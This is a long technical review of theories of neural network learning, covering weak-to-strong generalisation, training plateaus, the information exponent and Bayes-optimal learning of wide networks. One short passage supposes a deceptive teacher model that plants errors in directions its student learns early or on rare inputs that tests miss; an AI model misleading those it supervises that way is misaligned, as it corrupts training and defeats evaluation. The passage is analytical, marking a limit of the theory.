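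No stopping time can bring the error below ε² in this example, because nothing in the student's training indicates that the teacher's 90% should have been 100%. This limit allows a larger proportional improvement when the teacher is better. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could have a student with an error of 0.0001, but for a teacher with an error of 0.5, the student's error can be no lower than 0.25. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error cannot be much smaller than the square of the teacher's. They also showed that it can be as low as the teacher's error to the power 1.49 for ReLU features and to the power 2 for certain linear networks.

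Assuming Gaussian equivalence holds, Oliveira and Paquette raised the exponent for ReLU to 2 in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026). For a pure degree-two target and a teacher with d³ features, the teacher's error falls like 1/d and the student's like 1/d². Simulations with up to 28 inputs closely followed their formulas.

They also found that the gain is smaller for some targets. If about 1/d of the target's variance has degree four, d³ features are too few to represent that part. The teacher's labels then contain almost no information about it, and the best student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor. With d⁵ features, the teacher can represent both parts, but a single stopping time may not suit both. If the degree-four part is very weak, the student will also have copied the teacher's errors in other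 degree-four directions by the time it has learned that part. In their example, the best exponent is 5/3.

A practitioner would also need some true labels to choose when to stop training, because the student's error on the teacher's labels keeps falling throughout. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training too long on weak labels, based on error bounds and experiments with language models.

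### When weak labels beat true ones

Ildiz and colleagues studied whether a student can do better when trained on a weak teacher's labels than on true ones, mainly in linear regression without a ridge penalty. They found that it can when there are fewer examples than parameters, but not when there are more.

A student with few examples cannot learn the low-variance directions, so the contribution of these directions to the labels acts as noise. A teacher that ignores them removes that noise. Suppose the variance of the i-th direction falls as i^(−2), the true weights are equally large in every direction, and the labels are noiseless. The best teacher of this kind then keeps roughly the first n directions, where n is the number of examples, and the student's error is 24% lower than with true labels, according to the formula of Ildiz and colleagues. The reduction is the same for every large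 n, so the scaling exponent does not change. They proved that the exponent stays the same even if the teacher's weights are chosen freely to help the student.

This teacher is weak only in that it uses fewer features. It has the true weights for the features it keeps, an advantage that real weak models lack. In a test on CIFAR-10, Ildiz and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on predictions from each of three small convolutional networks. The student was more accurate than its teacher each time, but never as accurate as a ResNet-50 trained on the true labels.

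Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, found that a student can have a better scaling exponent than its teacher. Ildiz and colleagues compared the student with one trained on true labels, so the two results do not contradict each other. In the newer model, both teacher and student have finite data, a finite number of random features and a ridge penalty. The student cannot improve the exponent if the teacher's settings are optimal. Otherwise, the student can sometimes reach the best possible exponent, even when the teacher's error does not fall at all with more data.

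An unregularised teacher trained on noisy labels can have this problem. When the variances fall as i^(−2), fitting the noise adds an excess error of about σ², however many examples the teacher has. Much of that error lies in low-variance directions, which a student with a suitable ridge hardly learns. The student is correcting error caused by the teacher's poor tuning, and anyone with the teacher's data could get the same exponent by choosing a better ridge for the teacher.

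The limit of ε² applies to squared error. Classification can allow much larger gains because it depends only on the sign of the output. A student whose output is 0.01 times the target has a squared error equal to 98% of the target's variance, but it classifies every example correctly. In a model by Wu and Sahai, the teacher's labels are hardly better than random guesses, yet in one of two phases the student classifies new examples almost perfectly.

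### Errors that a student copies

In the random-feature models, a teacher's errors come from the chance selection of its features and are scattered over many weak directions. Human supervisors and language models also make systematic errors, such as preferring long answers to correct ones. If the stray 0.09 in the earlier example lay along one direction of variance 1, the student would learn it as fast as the target, and at t = 7 its error would be 0.10, the same as the teacher's. Neither more labels from the same teacher nor a wider student would help.

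A pretrained student might resist some systematic errors because it already has a good representation of the task. The student in these models starts from zero, so the theory cannot show how much of GPT-4's advantage came from its earlier training and how much from the effect Medvedev and colleagues found.

A deceptive teacher is a harder case. It could put its errors in directions that the student learns early, or give false labels only on rare inputs that a test set is unlikely to contain. The second strategy would barely raise the average squared error. None of these models includes a teacher that chooses its errors for their effect on the student, so their favourable results do not apply to deceptive teachers.

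## Two-layer networks that learn features by gradient descent

Random-feature students learn only their output weights. When the hidden weights are also trained, the output is no longer linear in the trained weights, so the formulas for ridge regression do not apply. Theorists can still solve the training exactly when the network has many inputs and a few hidden units, and each step uses a new example.

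### The equations of Saad and Solla

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla solved this problem for the soft committee machine, a network whose output is the unweighted sum of its hidden units' outputs. Each hidden unit applies an S-shaped function, g(u) = erf(u/√2), to a weighted sum of the d inputs. The student has K hidden units and the teacher has M. Training changes only the student's hidden weights.

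For a Gaussian input x, student unit i computes the weighted sum uᵢ = wᵢ·x, and teacher unit n computes vₙ = w\*ₙ·x. The teacher's weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each example moves the weights of student unit i from wᵢ to

wᵢ + (η/d) δᵢ x, with δᵢ = g′(uᵢ) × (teacher's output − student's output),

where η is the learning rate. The order parameters are three tables of overlaps: Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·w\*ₙ between student and teacher units, Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ among student units, and Tₙₘ = w\*ₙ·w\*ₘ among teacher units. Only the first two change during training.

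One example changes Rᵢₙ by (η/d) δᵢvₙ, which is tiny when d is large. Over a small fraction of d examples, the overlaps hardly move, while the random differences between examples average out. With α = n/d as a measure of time, this gives

dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢvₙ⟩,

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢuₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖuᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over inputs. The last term arises because each step adds a multiple of the same x to both weight vectors, and the squared length of x is about d.

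The averages involve only the weighted sums. For a new input, these sums are jointly Gaussian and their covariances are the overlaps, as in the replica calculation. The right-hand sides therefore depend only on the overlaps, so the equations are closed. In a companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla wrote every average in closed form. With three hidden units in each network, there are 15 equations to solve, even if the student has a million inputs and three million weights.

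*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) proved that the equations become exact as d grows. Over any fixed range of α, the typical gap between the overlaps in a real training run and those given by the equations shrinks like 1/√d. The proof covers smooth, bounded activation functions, so it does not apply to ReLU.

### The plateau

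Saad and Solla studied a student network learning from a teacher network, each with three hidden units, at a learning rate of 0.1. The test error, defined here as half the mean squared difference between the two outputs, is 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero. During training, the student's error quickly falls to about 0.02, stays there for a long time, and then falls towards zero.

On this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. Each student vector points along the sum of the three teacher vectors, about 55 degrees from each of them. For small learning rates, the equations give an overlap of 0.26 with each teacher unit and an error of 0.0203. At higher learning rates, the plateau error is slightly higher because the student vectors also have random components outside the space spanned by the teacher vectors.

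The student gets stuck because identical hidden units receive identical gradients, so gradient descent cannot separate them. Three copies of one unit can reproduce 96% of the teacher's squared output. But this state is unstable. If a student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, the difference grows exponentially, by a factor of e every 21.7/η examples per input. Halving the learning rate η therefore doubles the length of the plateau.

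The time a difference takes to grow also depends on the starting weights. At η = 0.1, a difference of 0.03, which is typical for random weights with 1,000 inputs, takes about 260 examples per input to reach 0.1. Saad and Solla started with overlaps below 10⁻¹², and from there reaching 0.1 takes about 5,500 examples per input.

The plateau ends when the student units specialise, each aligning with one teacher unit and losing its overlap with the others. Small random differences between the student units at the start determine which teacher unit each one aligns with. If the learning rate is below about 5.4/K, the error then falls exponentially to zero. A student with fewer hidden units than its teacher goes through similar stages, but its final error is above zero and roughly proportional to the number of missing units.

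Plateaus also occur when a network trains on a fixed data set instead of new examples at every step. In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr and co-workers found them in simulations of such training. A replica calculation predicted them quantitatively when the learning rate was small enough.

### Students larger than their teacher

Goldt, Advani and colleagues used the equations to ask what happens when the student has more hidden units than it needs. They added noise of variance σ² to the teacher's labels and kept the learning rate constant, so the error settles at a value above zero. For S-shaped units, a small learning rate and fixed output weights, this value is

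(ησ²/2π) × (K − M + M/√3).

Each of the student's K − M surplus hidden units has no teacher unit to match and fits only noise. When the teacher has four hidden units, a student with eight has 2.7 times the final error of a student with four. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, did not help the larger students in any of the experiments.

When the student also trained its output weights, the result reversed. In one run with two teacher units and five student units, two student units copied the first teacher unit and three copied the second. The output weights of each group added up to approximately the output weight of the teacher unit it copied, so the student was averaging several noisy estimates of the same unit. For a teacher with a single hidden unit, the final error falls as 1/K. Some larger students did not reach this solution because they stayed on a plateau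 where their units were unevenly divided among the teacher's.

For ReLU and linear units, when both layers were trained, the error did not change with the size of the student. Under the same algorithm, a larger network can therefore have a higher, lower or unchanged error, depending on the activation function and on which layers are trained. This is evidence against the idea that stochastic gradient descent by itself explains why very large networks generalise.

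The calculation needs the number of hidden units to stay fixed as d grows. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) extends one-pass training to students and teachers whose width grows with d, but again with fixed output weights.

### The information exponent

The length of the plateau depends on how fast small overlaps grow, and for some teachers they grow far more slowly than for the soft committee machine. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, calculated how slowly they grow for a single neuron. The student and teacher have the same activation function f and weight vectors of length one, so the average loss depends only on the cosine m between the two vectors.

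The information exponent k is the lowest positive power of m in the expansion of this loss around m = 0. For Gaussian inputs, it is the degree of the first nonzero term after the constant in the Hermite expansion of f. ReLU has k = 1, x² and |x| have k = 2, and the cubic Hermite polynomial x³ − 3x has k = 3. The cube x³ has k = 1 because it equals x³ − 3x plus 3x.

Near m = 0, the average gradient pushes m upwards in proportion to m^(k−1). A random start gives a cosine m of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000 inputs. When k = 1, the push does not depend on m, and the student needs on the order of d examples. When k = 2, m grows exponentially from its small initial value, and the student needs on the order of d log d examples.

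For k = 3 or more, two requirements determine the number of examples n:

- The push must have time to act. Each step increases m by about (η/d)m^(k−1), so escaping from m = 1/√d takes about d^(k/2)/η steps.
- The noise must not overwhelm the start. Each example also moves m randomly by about η/d, which adds up to η√n/d after n steps. To keep this below 1/√d, the learning rate can be at most about √(d/n).

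Substituting the largest allowed learning rate into the first requirement gives n = d^(k−1). Ben Arous and colleagues proved that online gradient descent succeeds with this many examples, up to a factor of (log d)², and fails with far fewer.

The student uses almost all of these examples to find the teacher's direction. In simulations with 3,000 inputs and the cubic Hermite polynomial, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples, and the student had used most of them before its cosine with the teacher was appreciable. When they started the student at a cosine of 0.5, it converged within 1.5 million examples, and so did a student learning x². Once the cosine is large, the student needs order d more examples for any k.

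The theorem assumes that the student's activation function suits the task. If the teacher computes x² − 1 and the student is linear, the average loss is the same for every m, so the student moves at random no matter how much data it gets.

### A thousand inputs and a cubic target

Kernel regression needs even more examples to learn the cubic Hermite target. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) recall in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that a network with a frozen random first layer needs on the order of d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q in d inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about a billion examples for the cubic target, compared with about a million for gradient descent on the neuron. These counts are rough because they leave out constants, which can be significant. For example, a general cubic polynomial in 1,000 variables has about 167 million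 cubic coefficients, a sixth of a billion.

The gap arises because a kernel treats all directions alike and has to estimate all the cubic terms, whereas a neuron that has found the teacher's direction only has to learn a function of one variable. The gap is even larger for the plain cube, because the neuron can find the direction from the cube's linear term after a few thousand examples, while the kernel still needs about a billion to learn the cubic part.

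### One large step

A network can also find the direction from a single gradient step on a large batch, instead of training on one example at a time. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues analysed such a step with a learning rate that grows in proportion to the width. The step changes the hidden weights substantially, so training leaves the lazy regime at once.

With a batch of order d examples, all the hidden units move towards one direction, the average of the label times the input. With order d² examples, they can learn several directions. If the Hermite expansion of the target starts at degree ℓ, which Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues call the leap index, the step needs order d^ℓ examples. The cubic target takes a billion examples, as many as kernel regression and a thousand times as many as online training. But many computers can compute the gradient in parallel, whereas online training must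 take its million steps one after another.

One learned direction can be enough to improve on frozen features. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues compared the targets z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three of the 256 inputs, using batches of 1,024 to 4,096 examples. In both cases the first layer learned only the direction of z₁. For the first target, the output layer could then also fit the product, because z₁z₂ is linear in z₂ for any given z₁. For the second, the step gave no advantage over random features, because knowing z₁ does not help predict z₂z₃.

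### Staircases

A second step on a new batch can use the direction found in the first. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the first step finds z₁ from the linear term. For a given z₁, the target has a linear term in z₂, which the second step finds, and the third step finds z₃ in the same way. Abbe and co-workers introduced such targets and called them staircase functions. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues proved that a fixed number of steps, each with order d new examples, is enough to learn all the directions in a staircase. Online training also needs only order d examples in total, but it takes order d steps.

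If the target is z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the student stops learning after it finds z₁, because the target lacks an intermediate term such as z₁z₂. The two unknown directions, z₂ and z₃, appear only as a product, with no linear term in either one alone.

Changing one sign in the target can prevent the student from learning a direction. Let a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂² equals √2 a + 2ab, and the student learns first a and then b. If the minus sign is changed to a plus, the target becomes √2 a + a² + b², which is the same for b and −b, so the student can't learn b in any finite number of these steps.

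This is also why the soft committee machine has a plateau. Swapping two of the teacher's hidden units does not change its output. The student can learn the sum of the teacher's vectors from the linear term, but because of this symmetry, that term gives no information about the differences between them.

### Using the same examples twice

All these counts assume that the student sees each example once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that repeating a batch can greatly reduce them. In one experiment, a single ReLU neuron was trained on the cubic Hermite target with 5,000-dimensional inputs and 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the student had a clear overlap with the teacher. With a new batch of the same size at each step, it learned nothing. Online training would need about 25 million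 examples by the d² rule.

After the first step, the overlap with the teacher is still close to zero, but the step has added each training input to the weights, scaled by a small multiple of its label y. When the second step reuses an example, the example's weighted sum has therefore shifted by an amount that depends on y. The second gradient multiplies y by the slope of the activation function at this shifted sum, which also depends on y. So the second step contains averages of y²x and y³x as well as yx.

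Let u be the teacher's weighted sum, so that y = u³ − 3u. The average of yu is zero, so one step on new data does not move the student towards the teacher. The average of y²u is also zero, but the average of y³u is 324, and this does move the student towards the teacher when data is reused. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues call the first step "hidden progress". They proved that, for suitable smooth activation functions, two steps on the same order d examples are enough to learn every direction that correlates with some polynomial of the label. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and co-workers that reusing data could help only up to a limit that depended on the leap.

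Symmetric targets remain hard to learn. The quartic Hermite polynomial u⁴ − 6u² + 3 has the same value at u and −u, and so does any function of it. The average of F(y)u is therefore zero for every function F, and in the experiments neither repeated nor new batches produced an overlap. For a similar reason, the networks cannot learn the second direction of a symmetric two-unit committee.

The table compares the methods on the cubic Hermite target, leaving out constants and logarithms. Damian and co-workers' smoothed-loss method averages the loss over nearby weights.

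| Method | Order of examples | With 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | d³ | 1 billion |
| One large step | d³ | 1 billion |
| One example at a time | d² | 1 million |
| One example at a time, smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Repeated steps on one batch | d | A few thousand |

The last entry is the number of examples needed to find the direction, after which order d more are enough to learn the function accurately. Engineers usually make several passes over their data, so for many targets the information exponent overstates the difficulty of practical training. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues suggest that even a single pass over real data may have the same effect as several passes, because real data sets contain many near-duplicates.

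### Dynamical mean-field theory

The Saad–Solla equations cannot describe training on repeated batches. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, explain that when the size of the training set is proportional to d, the weighted sums on the training examples are no longer Gaussian. The overlaps then do not determine the averages in the equations, and the particular training set acts as quenched disorder.

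Dynamical mean-field theory deals with this by following one typical training example through time. At each step, the example pushes the weights along its own input, and because that input's squared length is about d, the push changes the example's own weighted sum noticeably. The other examples push in nearly perpendicular directions, and their many small effects add up to Gaussian noise. For one hidden unit, the weighted sum at step t is

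h(t) = ξ(t) − η Σ R(t, s) ℓ′(s), summed over all earlier steps s.

Here ξ(t) is Gaussian noise, ℓ′(s) is the derivative of the example's loss with respect to its weighted sum at step s, and R(t, s) measures how much of a perturbation at step s remains at step t. The covariance of the noise at two steps is the overlap of the student's weights at those steps, and the noise is also correlated with the teacher's weighted sum. A corresponding equation, with its own noise and memory terms, describes one typical weight.

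The two equations are coupled: averages over typical examples give the noise and memory for the weights, and averages over typical weights give the noise and memory for the examples. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so we can solve the equations forward in time. However, the order parameters depend on two times, as in the scaling-law model with reused data, so each has a million entries for 1,000 steps. If every example is new, it has no earlier pushes, so the sum disappears and the weighted sums are Gaussian again.

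Sompolinsky and Zippelius developed an early version of the theory for spin glasses in 1981. Ben Arous and co-workers made it rigorous for spin glasses in 1997, and Dandi, Troiani and colleagues relied on more recent proofs for learning problems. Their results take d to infinity with the number of steps fixed, so they do not cover an escape from symmetry that takes more steps as d grows. Huang and Deng also describe using the theory in very wide networks to track how hidden representations change, instead of assuming a frozen kernel.

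### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, can learn in steps even though it has no nonlinear units. It computes a linear function of its input, but the output depends on products of weights, so the training equations are nonlinear. Simon and colleagues recount the solution that Saxe and co-workers published in 2014, which assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a very small learning rate, and initial weights aligned with the task.

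The correlations between inputs and labels then split into independent modes, each of which connects one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s. In a network with two layers, the strength a that the student has learned so far is the product of one number from each layer. If these two numbers start out equal, gradient descent gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

A mode that starts near zero grows slowly, because its growth rate is proportional to its size. It then rises steeply and levels off at its strength s. Suppose two modes have strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The stronger mode is half learned at t = 1.33, when the weaker has reached only 1.4% of its final size. The weaker mode is half learned at t = 3.45. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a pause between them.

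An ordinary linear regression on the same inputs follows da/dt = s − a. Both modes are half learned at t = 0.69, so the ordering comes entirely from the second layer. Simon and colleagues list several changes that strengthen the ordering, including smaller initial weights, more layers and noisier gradients. The ordering may help generalisation if the strong modes are signal and the weak ones mostly noise, since training can stop after the network learns the strong modes and before it learns the weak ones.

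### Evidence from real data

The order in which real networks learn agrees with these models. Kalimeris and colleagues observed in 2019 that networks first fit the best linear classifier and then learn increasingly complex functions. The plateau of two-layer networks on odd and even MNIST digits, described earlier, fits this pattern. These observations support the sequence of stages but do not test the predicted numbers of examples.

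Goldt, Advani and colleagues made a more quantitative check by using MNIST images as inputs to their student and teacher. The final error rose with the number of surplus hidden units, as it did for Gaussian inputs. An artificial teacher still generated the labels, so the experiment tests the assumption about the inputs but not the one about the task.

Loss curves of large models are often smooth, without visible plateaus. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues used a model to show that a smooth curve is compatible with stepwise learning, but it is equally compatible with fixed features.

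Trained networks also outperform kernels outside Gaussian models. Simon and colleagues cite Vyas and co-workers (2022) among the evidence that linearised networks need more data than real ones. But the gap can be modest. In the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, regression with the tangent kernel of a pretrained network was only about three percentage points less accurate than training all the weights, whereas the two methods differed a thousandfold in the data they needed for the cubic target. Pretraining had already supplied useful features, and image labels usually have some linear relation to the pixels, so both methods had an easier task than learning a pure cubic polynomial.

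## Optimal learning of a multilayer network

Theorists had solved feature learning in two-layer networks with only a few hidden units. Practical networks often have several hidden layers, each about as wide as its input. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025, published in Physical Review X in 2026), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues calculated the lowest error that any student can reach when a random network of this kind labels the data. Of this group, only Barbier also worked on the proof of the replica formula for the single neuron.

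### Six classes of solvable network

Barbier and colleagues sort earlier theories of fully connected networks into five classes according to the simplification that made each one solvable.

| Class | Simplification | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The number of hidden units stays fixed as d grows | Functions that depend on many directions |
| Frozen | Hidden weights are random, or so numerous that they barely move | Features that suit the task |
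| Linear | No unit has an activation function | All nonlinear functions |
| Quadratic | A single hidden layer squares its weighted sums | All terms above degree two |
| Too few data | The number of examples grows only like d | Nearly everything but the linear part of the target |

The committee machine is the standard narrow network. *The committee machine*, by Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, proves the physicists' formulas for this network's optimal error. In random-feature and neural tangent kernel models, the features stay fixed during training. Very wide networks can learn features if their output weights are small enough, but they then behave like kernel machines whose kernel depends on the data.

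The last class in the table has realistic networks but unrealistically small data sets. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, found that kernel methods are optimal for this class. With on the order of d² examples, they observed that the test error of trained networks vanished while kernels learned only a quadratic approximation, but they had no theory for this case.

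The new theory covers this sixth class in the limit where d, the width k of each hidden layer and the number of examples n go to infinity together, with k/d and α = n/d² fixed. The number of weights also grows like d², so it stays comparable to the number of examples. Barbier and colleagues point out that the Chinchilla rule also keeps parameters and tokens in proportion, although language models are far more complicated.

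With one hidden layer, the teacher computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d)

from Gaussian inputs, and the labels contain a little noise. Several of the experiments use d = 150 and k = 75, which gives 11,325 weights, and at this size α = 1 means 22,500 examples. The student is Bayes-optimal, so it has the teacher's architecture and knows the distribution of the teacher's weights and the noise level. No real data set comes with such information.

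### Quadratic networks

The quadratic network is the closest of the earlier models. If φ(u) = u², the output depends on the hidden weights only through the d × d matrix

S = Σ vᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Each label is then a noisy weighted sum of the entries of S, and learning means estimating S. For d = 150 inputs, S has 11,325 distinct entries. This number grows as d², so it is natural to use on the order of d² examples.

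*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) derived a formula for the optimal error, and *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (Xu, Maillard and colleagues, 2025) proved it. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues also trained quadratic networks by gradient descent on noiseless labels. Averaging the outputs of networks trained from different random starts gave the optimal error.

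However, a student with quadratic hidden units cannot identify the teacher's individual units, even from unlimited data. Suppose two units have equal output weights and weighted sums a and b. Replacing these sums with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so both pairs give the same labels and the student can predict perfectly without specialising.

Theorists know more about how quadratic networks train than about the general case. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025), Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues derived scaling laws for stochastic gradient descent when the teacher's output weights fall as a power law and its width grows more slowly than d. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies training with very small steps.

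### The terms above degree two

For a general activation function, the Hermite expansion splits the teacher's output into terms of increasing degree. The linear term has 150 coefficients, which the student learns almost perfectly from order d² examples. The quadratic term is again a matrix with 11,325 entries. The cubic term has 573,800 coefficients, far too many to estimate individually from tens of thousands of examples.

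But the same 11,325 weights determine the coefficients of every degree, so a student that finds the teacher's hidden units learns all the higher-degree terms at once. Otherwise, it must treat those terms as noise.

For ReLU units and output weights with mean zero, the linear term makes up 73% of the variance of the teacher's output, the quadratic term 23%, and all higher terms 3%. Once the student has learned the first two terms, finding the hidden units can therefore remove nearly all of the remaining error, which is a small part of the initial error.

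Two kinds of order parameter describe the student's progress. R₂ is the overlap between the student's matrix S and the teacher's, scaled so that 1 means a perfect match. Q(v) is the overlap between the hidden weights of student and teacher for units with output weight v. In the ReLU example, the error is

0.080(1 − R₂) + ⟨v²[g(1) − g(Q(v))]⟩,

where the angle brackets average over the output weights. The function g collects the higher terms and equals 0.011 at Q = 1. It contains only fourth and higher powers of Q for ReLU, so a partial match is worth little. At Q = 0.5, the student gains only 4% of what a perfect match would give.

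### Joining replicas to random matrices

The replica method requires counting the students with given overlaps. For a single neuron, fixing the overlap of two students constrains a sum of products of two weights, and the count splits into identical problems for one weight each. Fixing R₂ constrains a sum of products of four weights, because each entry of S is already a sum of products, and the count no longer splits into such problems.

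Barbier and colleagues therefore treat the matrix S itself as the unknown. Its entries depend on one another because they all come from the same hidden weights. They replace the true distribution of S with a simpler one that keeps this dependence and gives the correct average overlap between two students' matrices. The remaining problem is to recover S from a copy with random noise added to every entry.

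Solving this problem requires an average over all possible rotations of one large matrix relative to another. The Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral, which physicists already used in the theory of random matrices, gives this average in terms of the matrices' eigenvalues. The resulting formula for the average of log Z, divided by d², has three parts:

αΨ(K) + (k/d)⟨ψ(r(v)) − r(v)Q(v)/2⟩ + M(R₂, Q).

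The functions Ψ and ψ have the same roles as in the formula for the single neuron. K, the covariance between the outputs of two students that fit the data, depends only on R₂ and Q(v). r(v) is the counterpart of r. The matrix integral enters only through M. An older approach treated the entries of S as independent and gave too large an α for the start of specialisation.

The derivation is not fully rigorous. It assumes that the outputs of teacher and students on a new input are jointly Gaussian, which simulations with 300 inputs closely supported. The step that replaces the distribution of S is less certain. For a purely quadratic network with k below about d, the formula seems to favour students that match individual hidden units, which contradicts the theorem of Xu and colleagues. The two values of the average log Z differ by at most about 1%, so numerical error could explain the contradiction.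 A network with one hidden layer does not need the replacement if its activation function has no quadratic term, and Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact in that case.

### From the quadratic approximation to specialisation

With few examples, Q(v) is zero for every unit. The student learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher, and its error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or ±1. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase. The student learns features in a weak sense, because it adapts its weights to the teacher's matrix, but none of its hidden units resembles one of the teacher's.

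The best students specialise above a critical α. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this jump for one hidden layer. With ReLU units, k = d/2, very little label noise and equal output weights, it occurs at α = 0.22. For 150 inputs, that is about 5,000 examples, less than half the number of weights.

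At α = 5, the quadratic approximation has an error of 0.0122, of which 0.0113 comes from the higher terms. The specialised student's error is about 0.00001, roughly a thousand times lower.

The tanh function has no quadratic term, so before specialisation a tanh student can learn only the linear part of its teacher. Its error therefore stays constant as α grows and then drops abruptly.

Units with large output weights specialise first because they affect the labels most. In one test, the output weights had two sizes, 0.45 and 1.34. The units with the larger weight specialised first, and the others followed at α ≈ 5 for tanh units. With Gaussian output weights, specialisation spreads gradually from units with the largest weights to those with smaller ones, and for ReLU it begins at α = 0.02. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*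 (2026) also finds that the unit with the largest output weight specialises first, in a model whose output weights can follow a power law.

### Tests of the optimal error

To check the predicted errors, Barbier and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples networks according to how well they explain the training data. They started the sampling at the teacher's weights, and with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, the measured errors closely followed the predictions for the specialised student. This confirms that such a solution exists and has the predicted error, but a learner would not have the teacher's weights to start from.

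They compared the network with a random-feature model that had 33,750 trainable output weights, about three times the network's total number of weights, and chose the model's ridge penalty by cross-validation. The optimally trained network had a lower error with both ReLU and tanh activations.

One test used a message-passing algorithm that runs without access to the teacher's weights. It first estimates the linear term and subtracts it from the labels, then estimates S from what remains, treating the higher-order terms as noise. Its error followed the curve for the quadratic approximation, even at values of α where the best students have specialised.

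The last test replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST digits, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels so that sampling was feasible. At this size, the 60,000 training images allow α to reach about 2.9. The labels still came from a random tanh network. Given the covariance of the pixels, the theory agreed with the measured error except at small α. The disagreement there is probably because a few directions of the images have much larger variance than the rest. The experiment supports using Gaussian inputs as a substitute for images, but does not show that real labels behave like those of a random network. The theory does not yet cover correlated inputs for ReLU and other functions with a quadratic term.

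### Several hidden layers

With two hidden layers, learning proceeds from the input towards the output. The equations multiply the contribution of the second layer's overlap by a function of the first layer's overlap, so the student gains nothing by matching individual weights in the second layer until the first layer specialises. It can, however, learn part of the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix.

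The first layer's units differ in strength even if all the final output weights are equal, because each unit influences the output through many random second-layer weights, and their total varies from unit to unit. The strongest units can therefore specialise early.

Each additional layer multiplies the number of ways a student could learn some products of matrices but not others. To keep the equations manageable, Barbier and colleagues restricted the activation functions. A network with one hidden layer can use almost any function. With two hidden layers, the function must have no quadratic term, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU. With three or more, it must also have no linear term, so they used tanh with its linear part removed.

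Under this last restriction, all layers specialise at the same α, but the student matches the early layers more accurately than the later ones. Deeper teachers require more examples per layer. The simulations for three layers used only 30 to 50 inputs because the sampler got stuck in larger networks.

### Where training stops

The theory describes students that have finished learning and does not explain how training would produce them. In *How AI Learns*, Foffano reports that the group plans to find out whether practical training algorithms can reach the optimum. Their first experiments suggest that the algorithms cannot reach it in a reasonable time for some teachers.

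Barbier and colleagues trained students from random weights with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The teacher had ReLU units and equal output weights, and α was 5, more than 20 times the critical value. The error fell quickly to about twice that of the quadratic approximation and stayed there for a long time. Monte Carlo sampling from a random start stopped in the same state. This plateau lasts even though the student uses the same examples many times, unlike the plateau in the Saad–Solla equations, where the student sees each example only once.

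The factor of two arises because a single sampled network differs from the average of all such networks by as much as the teacher does. Averaging s networks reduces the factor to (s + 1)/s. A student with 500 hidden units, learning from a teacher with 100, reached the error predicted for an average of five networks, which is 1.2 times the error of the quadratic approximation. The surplus units seem to work like extra copies of the network, but they did not help the student specialise.

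With two hidden layers, Monte Carlo sampling stopped in a state where the first layer had specialised and the second had not, as one solution of the equations predicts. Adam stopped before either layer had specialised.

### How the time grows with size

To measure how long the plateau lasts, Barbier and colleagues varied d and counted the Adam updates needed to reduce the test error to 0.008, below the quadratic approximation's error of 0.0122. They chose the best batch size for each d, then fitted an exponential and a power law to the counts. They repeated the test for Monte Carlo sampling with a different activation function. The table shows the mismatch (χ²) between each fit and the measurements, where lower is better.

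| Teacher's output weights | Adam, exponential | Adam, power law | Monte Carlo, exponential | Monte Carlo, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6 | 32.3 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| +1 or −1 | 4.5 | 12.0 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

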